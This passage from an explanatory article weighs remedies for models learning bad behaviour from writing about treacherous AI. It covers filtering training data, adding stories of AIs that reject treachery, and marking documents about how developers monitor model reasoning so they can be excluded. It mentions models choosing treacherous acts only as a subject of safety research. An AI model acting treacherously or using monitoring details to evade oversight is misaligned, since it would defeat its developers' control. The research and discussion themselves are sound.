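Filtering warnings out of the training data is a poor remedy. The filter flagged more than 9 per cent of the main training text, and the resulting model made bad choices three times as often as the model trained on good stories. A model that knows nothing about AI risk would also be little use to safety researchers, and a filtered model with a web browser could find the warnings anyway.

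Adding good examples worked far better, though it lowered the average score across seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. Developers may not need to retrain a model from scratch, because adding the documents in the last 1 per cent of training gave most of the benefit. The good documents often described an AI that considered a treacherous act and decided against it, so training a model on accounts of the danger is apparently harmless if the training also includes accounts of systems that resist it. The researchers admit that any method that gives a model good values could also give it its owner's values.

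Asking people to stop writing about treacherous AI would have the greatest downside of any remedy, because legislators, customers and engineers need to know how these systems fail. The evidence that one more essay makes a model worse is also much weaker than the evidence that developers can offset the effect. There is a better case for keeping a few technical details out of training data, such as exactly how developers monitor a model's reasoning. Writers can put a unique string of characters in documents that contain these details so that developers can find and exclude them. The public can still read the documents, but the string works only if developers look for it and people who copy the text also copy the string.
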